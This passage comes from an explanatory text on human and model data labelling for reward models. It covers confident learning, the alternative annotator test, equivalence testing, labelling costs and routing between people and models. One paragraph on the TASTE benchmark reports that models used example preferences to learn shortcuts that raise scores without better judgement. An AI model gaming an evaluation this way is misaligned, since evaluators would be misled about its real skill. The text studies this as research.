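Developers can also use a model to look for mistakes in existing human labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a widely used method. The developer splits the dataset into parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and uses it to estimate the probability of each possible label for the items in the remaining part. Repeating this for every part gives each item probabilities from a classifier that was not trained on its label.

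The next step is to set a threshold for each label j:

t(j) = average probability of j across all items that annotators labelled j

If an item has a label other than j but its probability of j is at least t(j), the method counts that label as a likely error. If several labels pass their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one.

Suppose comments labelled "safe" have an average safe probability of 0.90, while those labelled "toxic" have an average toxic probability of only 0.60. The method uses these averages as thresholds, so it flags a "safe" comment with a toxic probability of 0.70 but not a "toxic" comment with a safe probability of 0.70. A simpler rule that dropped every label that differed from the classifier's prediction would remove both. The separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is generally more confident about one label than another.

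The counts also show which labels people confuse. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet had the broader label "projectile". Since a missile is a projectile, the confusion may come more from overlapping categories than from careless annotators.

Confident learning assumes that each item has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label, not on how difficult the item is. Preference data often break both assumptions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software based on confident learning to flag suspect preferences and found many, whatever the source of the labels. But it argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so errors are not spread evenly. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes using a small set of clean labels to correct for the noise.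 Even with photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning did not closely match those that people recognised.

A large language model can flag likely label errors without being trained on the dataset. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared models' labels with the original ones and had experts relabel items where they differed. The more confident the model was, the more often the experts agreed with it. Where it was most confident, they agreed with it significantly more often than with the original labels. This supports sending items to an expert first when the model confidently disagrees with the label, but gives much less reason to delete a label when the model's confidence is low.

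*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several ways to find bad labels in preference pairs. One uses a model judge to score both answers. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset and flags the pairs where the preferred answer's average score is lower than the rejected answer's or leads it by the least. A third takes a vote among six public reward models. Each method has one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that swaps their preferred and rejected answers.

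Flipping flagged labels is riskier than removing them. If 60 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, removing all 100 eliminates 60 errors and loses 40 good labels. Flipping them corrects the 60 but turns the 40 good labels into errors.

### Verifying a small part by hand

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human checking with filtering on a much larger scale. The team, at Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets of model-written text, and kept 26 million after filtering. The team reports that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months suggests a figure closer to 100,000.

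The work began with eight rounds of human and model labelling. In each round, the team trained a reward model on model labels and tested it on human-verified ones. The team then searched for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. A group of language models labelled these pairs, using up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt.

In the second stage, which involved no people, the team trained another reward model using only the human-verified pairs. A pair passed the main filter only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

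The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the strongest earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. A separate experiment on the first stage shows how much the human labels contributed. Training on unfiltered data gave an average score of 72.2% after eight rounds, and filtering gave the following:

| Who guided the filtering | Rejected pairs removed | Rejected pairs flipped and kept |
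|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Models and people | 79.0% | 83.0% |

The annotators needed help to produce these gains. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0% to 71.4%. Giving them model-written notes on what to look for raised it to 72.1%, and also giving them search engines and language models raised it to 74.2%. Liu and colleagues still call this human annotation, because people made the final decision and were not allowed to rely entirely on a model. A buyer who needs labels made by people may not accept that definition.

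### Checking what the filter discarded

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comments, each labelled safe or toxic by one annotator. The developer has a model label them too and drops the 1,000 comments where the two labels differ. Some of the dropped human labels are mistakes, such as when a tired annotator marked a threat as safe. Others reflect a minority opinion, perhaps from someone who affectionately uses a word that most annotators find insulting. Others are correct, such as when the annotator recognised a coded slur that the model missed.

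The remaining 9,000 labels all match the model's only because the developer removed the ones that didn't, so the match is no evidence that they are correct. If several people label each comment, the filter can also hide real disagreement among them, because it removes every dissenting label when the model's label matches the majority's.

To measure the damage from discarding the 1,000 comments, the developer can draw a random sample of 200 of them. Several new annotators label each one without seeing the earlier labels, and they should include people with backgrounds similar to the original annotators'. The developer can also ask the original annotators to relabel the comments they labeled before, since someone who gives the same answer twice probably didn't make a careless mistake.

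Suppose this review finds 100 mistakes, 60 minority opinions and 40 cases where the model was wrong. Across all the discards, that suggests about 500 mistakes, 300 minority opinions and 200 model errors, so about half the discarded labels were worth keeping. Sampling error gives the estimate of model errors a 95% range of about 150 to 250, and errors by the new annotators add further uncertainty.

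The developer should also check whose labels the filter removed. If the 300 minority opinions came from a group that supplied 1,000 of the original labels, the filter removed at least 30% of that group's labels. It removed at most 700 of the other 9,000, or about 8%. It also helps to review a random sample of the retained comments, because the filter can't catch mistakes that the annotator and the model both made.

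Liu and colleagues did a similar check on random samples of pairs whose labels their filter had kept or flipped. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flips. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%.

These rates may be weak evidence about minority opinions. The Skywork annotators followed model-written guidelines for each pair, prioritized objective questions with little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences and that some discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

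*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter to preserve such preferences. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's labels that a general reward model disagrees with, which leaves a third to a half of the data. The method treats disagreement as a sign of a distinct cultural preference, so it will also keep mistakes by the group's annotators, though the same kind of audit can estimate how many.

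Developers can also test discarded material by training on it. While building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed pages that closely resembled others anywhere in the collection. This step, which used text matching and no quality classifier, removed about 90% of one snapshot of the web from 2013. They then trained one model on the text they kept from that snapshot and another on the text they removed, after removing duplicates within the second set. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, so they switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

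## Testing whether a model can replace human annotators

A model that labels or filters well on one task may do badly on another, so a developer has to test it on each new task. The test needs a small sample of items that several people have labelled independently.

Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a model all label the same 100 comments as toxic or safe. The workers all agree on 72 comments, and the model disagrees with them on 8 of those. On the other 28, one worker disagrees with the other two: Ana on 15, Ben on 9 and Chloe on 4. The model agrees with the majority on 12 of Ana's 15, 7 of Ben's 9 and 3 of Chloe's 4. Overall, it matches the majority on 64 of the unanimous comments and 22 of the split ones, or 86 of the 100.

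### Why an agreement score cannot settle the question

The model's 86% match is hard to interpret until the developer knows how well a person would have done. Ana matches the majority on 85 comments, Ben on 91 and Chloe on 96, but this comparison favors the workers, because each worker's own label counts toward the majority and the model's doesn't. With only 100 comments, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 91%.

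No single rate of agreement with annotators works as a pass mark for every task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared models with annotators on ten datasets. GPT-4o matched the annotators' majority label 68% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, and it failed the paper's test against all three experts. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the majority 69% of the time when tagging climate articles, and it passed against all four annotators. Sample size explains part of this difference, since each annotator had labelled about 1,900 items in the climate dataset and about 80 in the chatbot one. On a third task, with 16 possible labels, GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time but passed against four of the eight crowd workers, who agreed with one another 33% of the time.

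Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for agreement by chance, but a model's score alone doesn't show whether it could replace a human annotator. A kappa of 0.6 between a model and the majority vote could be better or worse than another annotator would achieve.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' alt-test compares the model with each annotator in turn. It needs at least three annotators and a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, with a record of who gave each label.

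The developer first leaves Ana out. For each comment, Ana's score is the share of the remaining workers, Ben and Chloe, who chose the same label as her, and the model's score is the share who chose the same label as the model. Each score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. For numerical ratings, the test uses the size of the errors instead, and for free text it uses a measure of similarity.

The developer then calculates two proportions:

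ρ(model) = share of items on which the model's score is at least as high as the annotator's

ρ(annotator) = share of items on which the annotator's score is at least as high as the model's

A tie counts towards both scores. Ana and the model tie when they choose the same label or when Ben and Chloe disagree with each other. The model is closer to Ben and Chloe on the 12 comments where only Ana dissented. Ana is closer on the 8 comments where the model disagreed with all three workers. The other 80 comments are ties, so ρ(model) is 0.92 and ρ(Ana) is 0.88.

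Since a model is cheaper than a person, the test lets it be slightly worse. The developer sets a cost allowance, ε, and tests whether the data support this claim:

ρ(model) > ρ(annotator) − ε

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.10 for crowd workers. This lets the model pass even if a worker is closer to the other annotators' labels on almost 10 more comments per 100 than the model.

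To test the claim, the developer gives each comment a value d. It is 1 if the annotator is strictly closer, −1 if the model is, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of comments. For Ana, d̄ = (8 − 12) / 100 = −0.04 and s is about 0.448, so t = −0.14 / 0.0448, or about −3.1. A more negative t is stronger evidence for the model. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if its true shortfall were exactly as large as the allowance.

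| Worker left out | Model closer | Worker closer | Ties | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 80 | −3.13 | 0.001 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 85 | −2.31 | 0.011 |
| Chloe | 3 | 8 | 89 | −1.52 | 0.066 |

Running three tests makes it more likely that the model wins one by luck, and the tests aren't independent because each annotator's labels help to score the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three annotators, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model wins the test with the largest p-value that falls below its limit, and every test with a smaller p-value. Here it wins Ana's and Ben's tests but not Chloe's.

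The winning rate is the share of annotators the model beats. In this example it is 2/3, so the model passes because it beats more than half. Calderon and colleagues give the pass mark both as above 0.5 and as at least 0.5, so a developer with an even number of annotators should decide beforehand whether half is enough.

Chloe was closer on 5 more of the 100 comments than the model was. That gap is within the allowance, so it doesn't show that the model is too much worse than she is, but 100 comments are too few to rule out a true gap of 10.

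To compare several models, Calderon and colleagues average ρ(model) across the annotators and call the result the average advantage probability. They interpret it as the probability that the model is as good as or better than a randomly chosen annotator. Here it is 0.92, but most of that comes from ties, and the model was strictly closer than the worker on only about 7% of comments.

### Choosing the allowance and the sample size

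The outcome can depend on the allowance. With the same labels, the model beats none of the three workers at an allowance of 0.05 and all three at 0.15. In real data, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.30, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore set the allowance and write down the reason for it before seeing any results.

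The recommended allowances are 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.20 for experts. Experts get the largest allowance because replacing them saves the most money and effort. But developers often hire experts because mistakes would be serious, and a lenient test suits those tasks poorly. Calderon and colleagues say the choice of allowance should depend partly on how serious mistakes would be. A developer labelling drug doses could justify a small allowance even when the annotators are doctors, and have them label more items to compensate for the stricter test.

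A smaller allowance needs more items because the test must detect a smaller difference. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, the best models usually passed with fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.20, and in half the datasets they needed fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.10, they typically needed 100 to 150. The advice to label 50 to 100 items is therefore optimistic for crowd work. With fewer than 30 items, the t-test's assumptions may fail, so Calderon and colleagues recommend a test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead.

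### What a pass can hide

A model can pass the test without doing anything useful if one label is rare. Suppose three annotators all flag the same 4 comments out of 100 as toxic, and each flags 3 more that the other two call safe. Compared with any one annotator, a program that labels every comment safe agrees less with the other two on 4 comments and more on 3. With an allowance of 0.10, t is −3.4 against every annotator, so the program has a perfect winning rate.

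Something similar happened in one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, where experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 and gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for consistency. Stronger models gave the top mark only about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues count this as a strength of the test, since Mistral's ratings were distributed like the experts'. But a rater that almost never reports an inconsistency doesn't help a developer who needs to find the inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. The developer can also run a separate test on items that at least one annotator flagged.

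The test also favors models that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always predicts the majority vote gets the highest possible average advantage, 1. Such a model's labels would leave out every minority opinion in the dataset, so passing the test is not evidence that a model reproduces the range of human views.

The result also depends on the annotators. If they are careless and label at random, the model will rarely pass, because nobody can align reliably with inconsistent labels. A failure may therefore be due to vague instructions or a subjective task rather than a weak model. A variant for projects with a single expert is easier to abuse. It tests whether the model is closer to the expert than non-experts are, so a developer could get the model to pass by recruiting poor non-experts. In either version, the annotators have to work unaided, because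 if two of the three paste the comments into a chatbot, the test mostly compares one model with another.

### Which tasks models passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, using simple prompts without examples. At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets, or on seven if beating exactly half the annotators doesn't count. The models are now out of date, so the variation within each dataset is more instructive than these counts, which are a poor guide to what current models can do.

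In a set of skin images, every model tested passed on questions about colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but the models struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. Another dataset had ten questions about chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers. All the models passed on whether an answer was sensitive, and all failed on four others. An overall pass can hide failures like these, so the developer should run the test separately for each question that annotators answer.

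The same applies to languages. A model that passes the test on English comments may miss insults in Minangkabau, a language spoken in Indonesia that has far less online text for a model to learn from. The developer would have to recruit at least three Minangkabau speakers and repeat the test. If that is too difficult, the developer has no evidence that the model can replace human annotators in that language.

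The prompt can also change the result. On the summary dataset, three models that had failed the test passed it when the prompt included four examples with the experts' majority label. The examples brought the distribution of the models' ratings closer to that of the experts'. Asking for written reasoning lowered performance in 45% of cases, and combining several models did no better than adding examples. Examples may not always help, since worked examples reduced agreement with human labels in earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues at Google. A developer who tries several prompts should choose among them using items that are not in the final test, because otherwise the chosen prompt may just happen to suit the test sample.

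### Testing whether a model blends into the group

The alt-test accepts a model that conforms more closely to the group than any of its members do. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model can replace an annotator without noticeably changing how much the group agrees.

The developer calculates Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human annotators, then replaces one annotator's labels with the model's labels for the same items and calculates alpha again. After doing this for each annotator in turn, the developer compares the average alpha of the mixed groups with the alpha of the all-human group.

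The developer uses bootstrapping to see how much these figures depend on the particular items. This means drawing many new samples from the existing items, with repeats allowed. He et al. drew 300 samples of 40 items each from a set of 100. They used the same samples for every group so that an unusually hard sample would affect all the groups alike.

An ordinary test that finds no significant difference does not show that two groups are equivalent, because a small or noisy sample can easily miss a difference. He and colleagues used a procedure called two one-sided tests (TOST), which requires positive evidence that any difference is small. The developer has to decide first how small is small enough. He and colleagues based this margin on the difference between two separate groups of people labelling the same items:

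margin = (alpha of group A − alpha of group B) × fraction

The fraction controls how strict the test is. Suppose the alphas are 0.52 and 0.44 and the developer chooses a fraction of 0.5, so the margin is half the gap between them, or 0.04. If putting the model into group A lowers the group's average alpha from 0.52 to 0.50, the difference is −0.02. One test checks whether the true difference is reliably above −0.04, and the other whether it is reliably below 0.04. The model passes only if both tests succeed, so the result depends on the larger of the two p-values.

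He and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o mini on two datasets. In MovieLens, people rated films from 1 to 5. In the PolitiFact data, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated the truth of statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale. As a control, He and colleagues also replaced people's labels with random ones.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
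| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Deciding p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Deciding p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed the test on MovieLens but failed it on PolitiFact. He and colleagues conclude that models are better substitutes for people on tasks about preference than on tasks that require knowledge. They point out that on PolitiFact, GPT-4o mini avoided "true" and "false" and chose ratings near the middle of the scale.

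The PolitiFact result is weak support for that conclusion. Alpha hardly changed when GPT-4o mini joined the group, and random labels came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. In a group of 43, replacing one person has little effect on alpha, whatever the replacement. The derivation by He and colleagues shows that the effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. The margin was also unstable. Its standard deviation across ten runs was 0.030, almost as large as its average.

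People also barely agreed with one another on either dataset. Both alphas are far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The PolitiFact statements have expert verdicts, and a model that always gave the right one would stand out from the human annotators. Resembling those annotators is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate. On MovieLens, the prompt told GPT-4o mini to act as "an average movie watcher", so its ratings are only predictions of people's opinions.

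The statistics also need changing before a developer relies on the method. TOST divides by a standard error, which shrinks as the number of observations grows, and He and colleagues count every bootstrap sample as a new observation. Drawing more samples can therefore lower the p-value without anyone labelling another item, and on MovieLens the p-values tended to fall as the number of samples rose. A safer approach is to use the bootstrap samples to find a 90% range for the difference in alpha, and to accept the model only if the whole range lies within the margin.

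The recommended minimum of 80 items is also too low. It comes from a formula in which He and colleagues set z, which represents the desired confidence, to 0.95. For 95% confidence in a one-sided test, z should be 1.645, which raises the minimum to about 240 items.

The alt-test is the better choice for most labelling projects, because the buyer wants good labels and does not need the model to imitate a typical annotator's mistakes. The equivalence test suits projects that study how much people disagree, because an overly consistent model would distort the result.

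### Evidence for and against replacement

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early claim that models could do better than the people they replaced, in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd-workers for text-annotation tasks*. Such a result depends on the workers as much as on the model. It can justify replacing that crowd on those tasks, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could replace experts.

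Experts who track political violence and other events have to work out which news reports describe the same event, then record details such as who was involved. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, compared three ways of doing both steps: a model alone, experts alone, and experts with help from a model.

When matching reports to events, the model found seven times as many true matches as a simple method based on shared words. Gu and colleagues still judged it far from able to replace the experts, but it was more useful as an assistant. Experts adopted 60% of the details it extracted and spent 25% less time on extraction with its help. The time saving is much smaller than the adoption rate, presumably because an expert has to read each suggestion and check it against the article before accepting it. An adopted detail may still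 be wrong, because a plausible suggestion can sway the person checking it.

Many published tests cover only one step of a job, such as assigning a topic to a preselected text. Gu and colleagues' study shows why a developer should test the full workflow. A report that the model misses at the matching stage never reaches the extraction stage, so accurate extraction can't make up for the miss.

Models have a better chance of beating annotators when the label is supposed to describe a whole group's opinion. Amin and colleagues (2026) ask when a model predicts a group's views more accurately than annotators do. The size of the panel is one reason it might. Suppose 70% of a community would call a certain comment toxic, and the developer asks five randomly chosen members. The standard error of the panel's estimate is

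√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. A model whose predictions are typically off by 10 points would be more accurate than this panel, and the developer would need 21 people to match it. With 100 people, the standard error falls to under 5 points and the panel is clearly better.

Averaging labels from more annotators reduces random error, but running a model more times doesn't reduce its bias. If the model consistently underestimates how offensive one community finds a word, all its labels for that word will share that bias. The developer can measure the bias only by surveying a large enough sample of the community on at least some items, so a model can reduce the number of people needed but can't replace them entirely.

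### Expert judgement without a known answer

Some kinds of expert judgement have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Such proposals often concern risks from future AI systems, so nobody can look up which is better, and the researchers' preferences serve as ground truth.

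Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety and assigned four of them to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' first opinions were nearly useless as labels. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers outside that person's discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Persuasion between partners can't explain this increase, because the comparison was with people outside the discussion. Discussion and confidence both mattered, since preferences held with less confidence showed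 no clear improvement.

Transcripts of the discussions show why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. But even careful researchers could have different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, which accounted for 23% of disagreements, or different views about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality, which accounted for 21%.

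For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would match the label 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. People would agree less often on ordinary pairs, which are less clear-cut.

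The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which is only just outside the range that guessing could plausibly produce. The other models all scored within that range. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do unusually well is more than one in three. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which is some evidence that it had a little real skill.

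The models fell short partly because they focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. When both proposals answered the same question, removing that question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

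Giving models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations show that they often used the examples to learn shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could raise its score this way without getting better at judging research, and the shortcut would fail if a different researcher supplied the labels.

When a model often disagrees with experts, the experts may be the ones who are mistaken, and an experiment can sometimes show who was right. A developer who wants to know which experiments will succeed should test the model against experimental results where they exist, and use expert preferences only for questions that no experiment has settled.

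## What labels cost and how to divide the work between people and models

A preference label from a model costs about a hundredth as much as one from a person. Paying to check the model's labels narrows the gap, but it stays large. Many projects therefore have a model label most items and spend the budget for human work where it helps most.

### Prices and annotators' pay

One human preference costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's preference costs less than $0.01, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People also cost much more than models in older estimates. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for people and $0.06 for models. Gilardi and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT cost about a thirtieth as much as crowd workers. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), 2,000 comparisons on Mechanical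 Turk cost $720, or $0.36 each, while ChatGPT made about 50,000 for $100.

The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the item takes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) spent $416 on crowd labels for 5,000 German TikTok comments, including a platform fee that added a third to the wages. Some comments went to three or six people, so the $416 covered about 8,150 judgements at $0.05 each. The comments were short, and in the main round workers averaged about ten seconds per judgement. A preference pair takes longer because the annotator has to read two whole answers. If that takes three minutes at $15 an hour, the wage is $0.75, and the same percentage fee brings the price to $1.

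*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. At those medians, a worker would earn $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns less than $12 an hour overall. Most respondents (87%) regularly got tasks without adequate training, and more than half of those working to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. These last two findings matter to anyone buying labels, though the survey is small and its sponsors campaign for better working conditions.

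Experts earn far more, though their pay is not always reliable. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for professionals such as lawyers and investment bankers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the data company Mercor, follows a writer who saw copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour and later joined Mercor. One of her later projects was harder than her first and paid $8 an hour less. Mercor cut another expert's time per task from 8 hours to 3.5, and a third worker stopped the timer and kept working unpaid to stay within the limit. Invoiced hours can therefore understate the work behind a label. Before the vendor adds its own fee, $10 buys four minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour or 13 minutes at $45.

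### The bill for 100,000 preference pairs

The estimate below uses prices of $1 per crowd label, $10 per expert label and $0.01 per model call. It also includes four costs that per-label prices leave out.

**Repeat labels.** *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. The annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of them, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. A single label on such a pair depends on who gives it, so the estimate allows three human labels per pair. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most, discarding up to 40% of a sample's annotations. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for HelpSteer3-Preference and dropped samples on which even the closest three differed widely. Such rules, like filtering with a model, can remove minority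 opinions along with careless work. For model labels, the estimate assumes that three models each judge every pair in both orders, which takes six calls per pair.

**Rejected work.** Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid 41 crowd workers to classify uses of the pronoun "they" and discarded the work of 23, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Hartmann first removed annotators who did worse than chance on the items that depended on context, then kept only the better half of the rest. The figures imply that about 8 of the 48 annotators (the crowd workers plus seven local students) failed the first step, so most of the 23 rejected workers did no worse than chance. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, two of eight recruits failed to qualify. The estimate assumes that the buyer rejects one label in five but still pays for it, so 300,000 usable labels require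 375,000 purchases.

**Review.** For HelpSteer2, the vendor had people review every annotation at least twice. The estimate includes much less review, with only one usable label in ten checked and each check priced the same as a label.

**Audit.** Three experts each label a random sample of 500 pairs, which costs $15,000 whoever produced the original labels.

| | Crowd workers | Experts | Models |
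|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Repeat labels | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Replacing rejected work | $75,000 | $750,000 | – |
| Review | $30,000 | $300,000 | – |
| Expert audit | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $420,000 | $4,065,000 | $21,000 |

Crowd labels cost 100 times as much as model labels in the first row and 20 times as much in the last. The audit accounts for over two-thirds of the cost of model labeling. A developer could save money by skipping it, but would then have no evidence that the labels bought with the other $6,000 were good.

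The costs in the model column depend heavily on how much the judge writes. *SP^2DPO* (2026) breaks the cost down into the number of pairs, models and prompts, the tokens each call reads and writes, and the price of each kind of token. Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens at $2 per million and writes 300 at $10 per million, so each call costs $0.006. If the judge writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning instead, each call costs $0.033, and 600,000 calls cost about $20,000 rather than $3,600.

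None of the columns includes the cost of writing the instructions, managing annotators or building the software. Hartmann adds that AI companies sell model calls at a loss, so current prices understate what the labels cost to produce.

Human annotators can also reveal faults in the task itself. Hartmann instructed them to class "everyone" as plural, but also to class statements that apply to all members of a group as generic. Many annotators followed the general rule and lost marks, which led Hartmann to revise the categories. Models tended to follow the instructions as written, so they scored well and didn't expose the inconsistency.

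The reported saving from model labels depends on which costs are counted. Hakimi and colleagues report that model labels cost roughly a tenth as much as human ones, but they compare 24,774 model labels for training with only 3,800 human labels. Per label, GPT-5.2 was nearly 80 times cheaper. Human labels for the 1,200 comments used in development and testing would add about $100 at the study's rate, three times the combined cost of the model labels and the filtering before them. An expert relabelled 120 of those comments to check the human labels and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%.

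### Routing items to people or models

Routing means using a rule to decide which items go to people and which to a model. In principle, an item should go to a person when

(model's chance of error − person's chance of error) × cost of a wrong label > extra price of a human label

If a human label costs $1 more than a model label and a wrong label does $5 of damage, a person should label the item whenever the model's chance of error is more than 20 percentage points higher than the person's. This rule is hard to apply because it requires estimating the model's chance of error on an item that nobody has labelled yet.

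In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) divided labeling between people and a model by predicting how well the resulting reward model would perform. Using 10,000 pairs with both human and model labels, they trained a model to make this prediction for any mixture of the two, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. Human labels were especially useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. The drawback is that someone first has to pay for a dataset with both kinds of label.

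Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with model labels only. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the results. The researchers then rank the pairs by the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser:

- Where the gap is large and positive, the reward model agrees strongly with the label, and the label stays.
- Where it is large and negative, the label contradicts the patterns in the rest of the data, and the researchers flip it without asking anyone.
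- People label the pairs just above that point, where the reward model disagrees with the label less strongly.

The next reward model trains on the model labels most likely to be right and on the human labels, each repeated several times so that the model labels don't outweigh them. The cycle then repeats.

On a set of dialogues, this raised the reward model's agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for only 6% of the pairs. On a set of summaries, with human labels for 7% of the pairs, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. How the researchers handled the labels mattered as much as how many they had. In a separate experiment on the dialogues, agreement reached 87.7% after five rounds when they repeated the human labels and left out doubtful model labels, and 75.8% when they did neither.

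The 6% and 7% figures come from the researchers themselves, most of whom worked at Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning services. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the study only simulated hiring annotators. Xu and colleagues also report that models trained on the mixed labels beat those trained on human labels alone, but the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people. If the 6% figure held for the 100,000 pairs above, the human labels would cost about $24,000, including repeats, rejections and review. Adding the model labels and the audit brings the total to about $45,000, roughly a ninth of the crowd bill, not counting the cost of training a reward model in every round.

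Savings are smaller in other work. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four models rate the questions that search engines use to clarify a query. Each model's output included its confidence, and an item went to a person if the average confidence was low or varied widely between models. The researchers set the thresholds on a human-labelled sample and found that 10% of the data was enough. The method cut human effort by 24% to 45% without a considerable loss of quality. The models can be equally confident in different ratings, so a developer should compare the ratings too.

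Newer routers use other signals and can send items to more destinations. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people check the labels most likely to be wrong until the budget runs out. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a production system for online shopping that chooses between a quick model answer, a slower one with reasoning, and human review. The human-reviewed items become new ground truth. The evaluation treats the reviewers' labels as correct, although the paper acknowledges that they can be inconsistent, especially for subjective rules.

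Routing makes it harder to measure the quality of the final dataset. Human annotators see mainly hard items, so their disagreement with the model overstates its error rate across the dataset. They also don't see the items on which the model was confidently wrong. An audit therefore needs its own random sample, including items that the router left to the model.

### Correcting model labels with a random human sample

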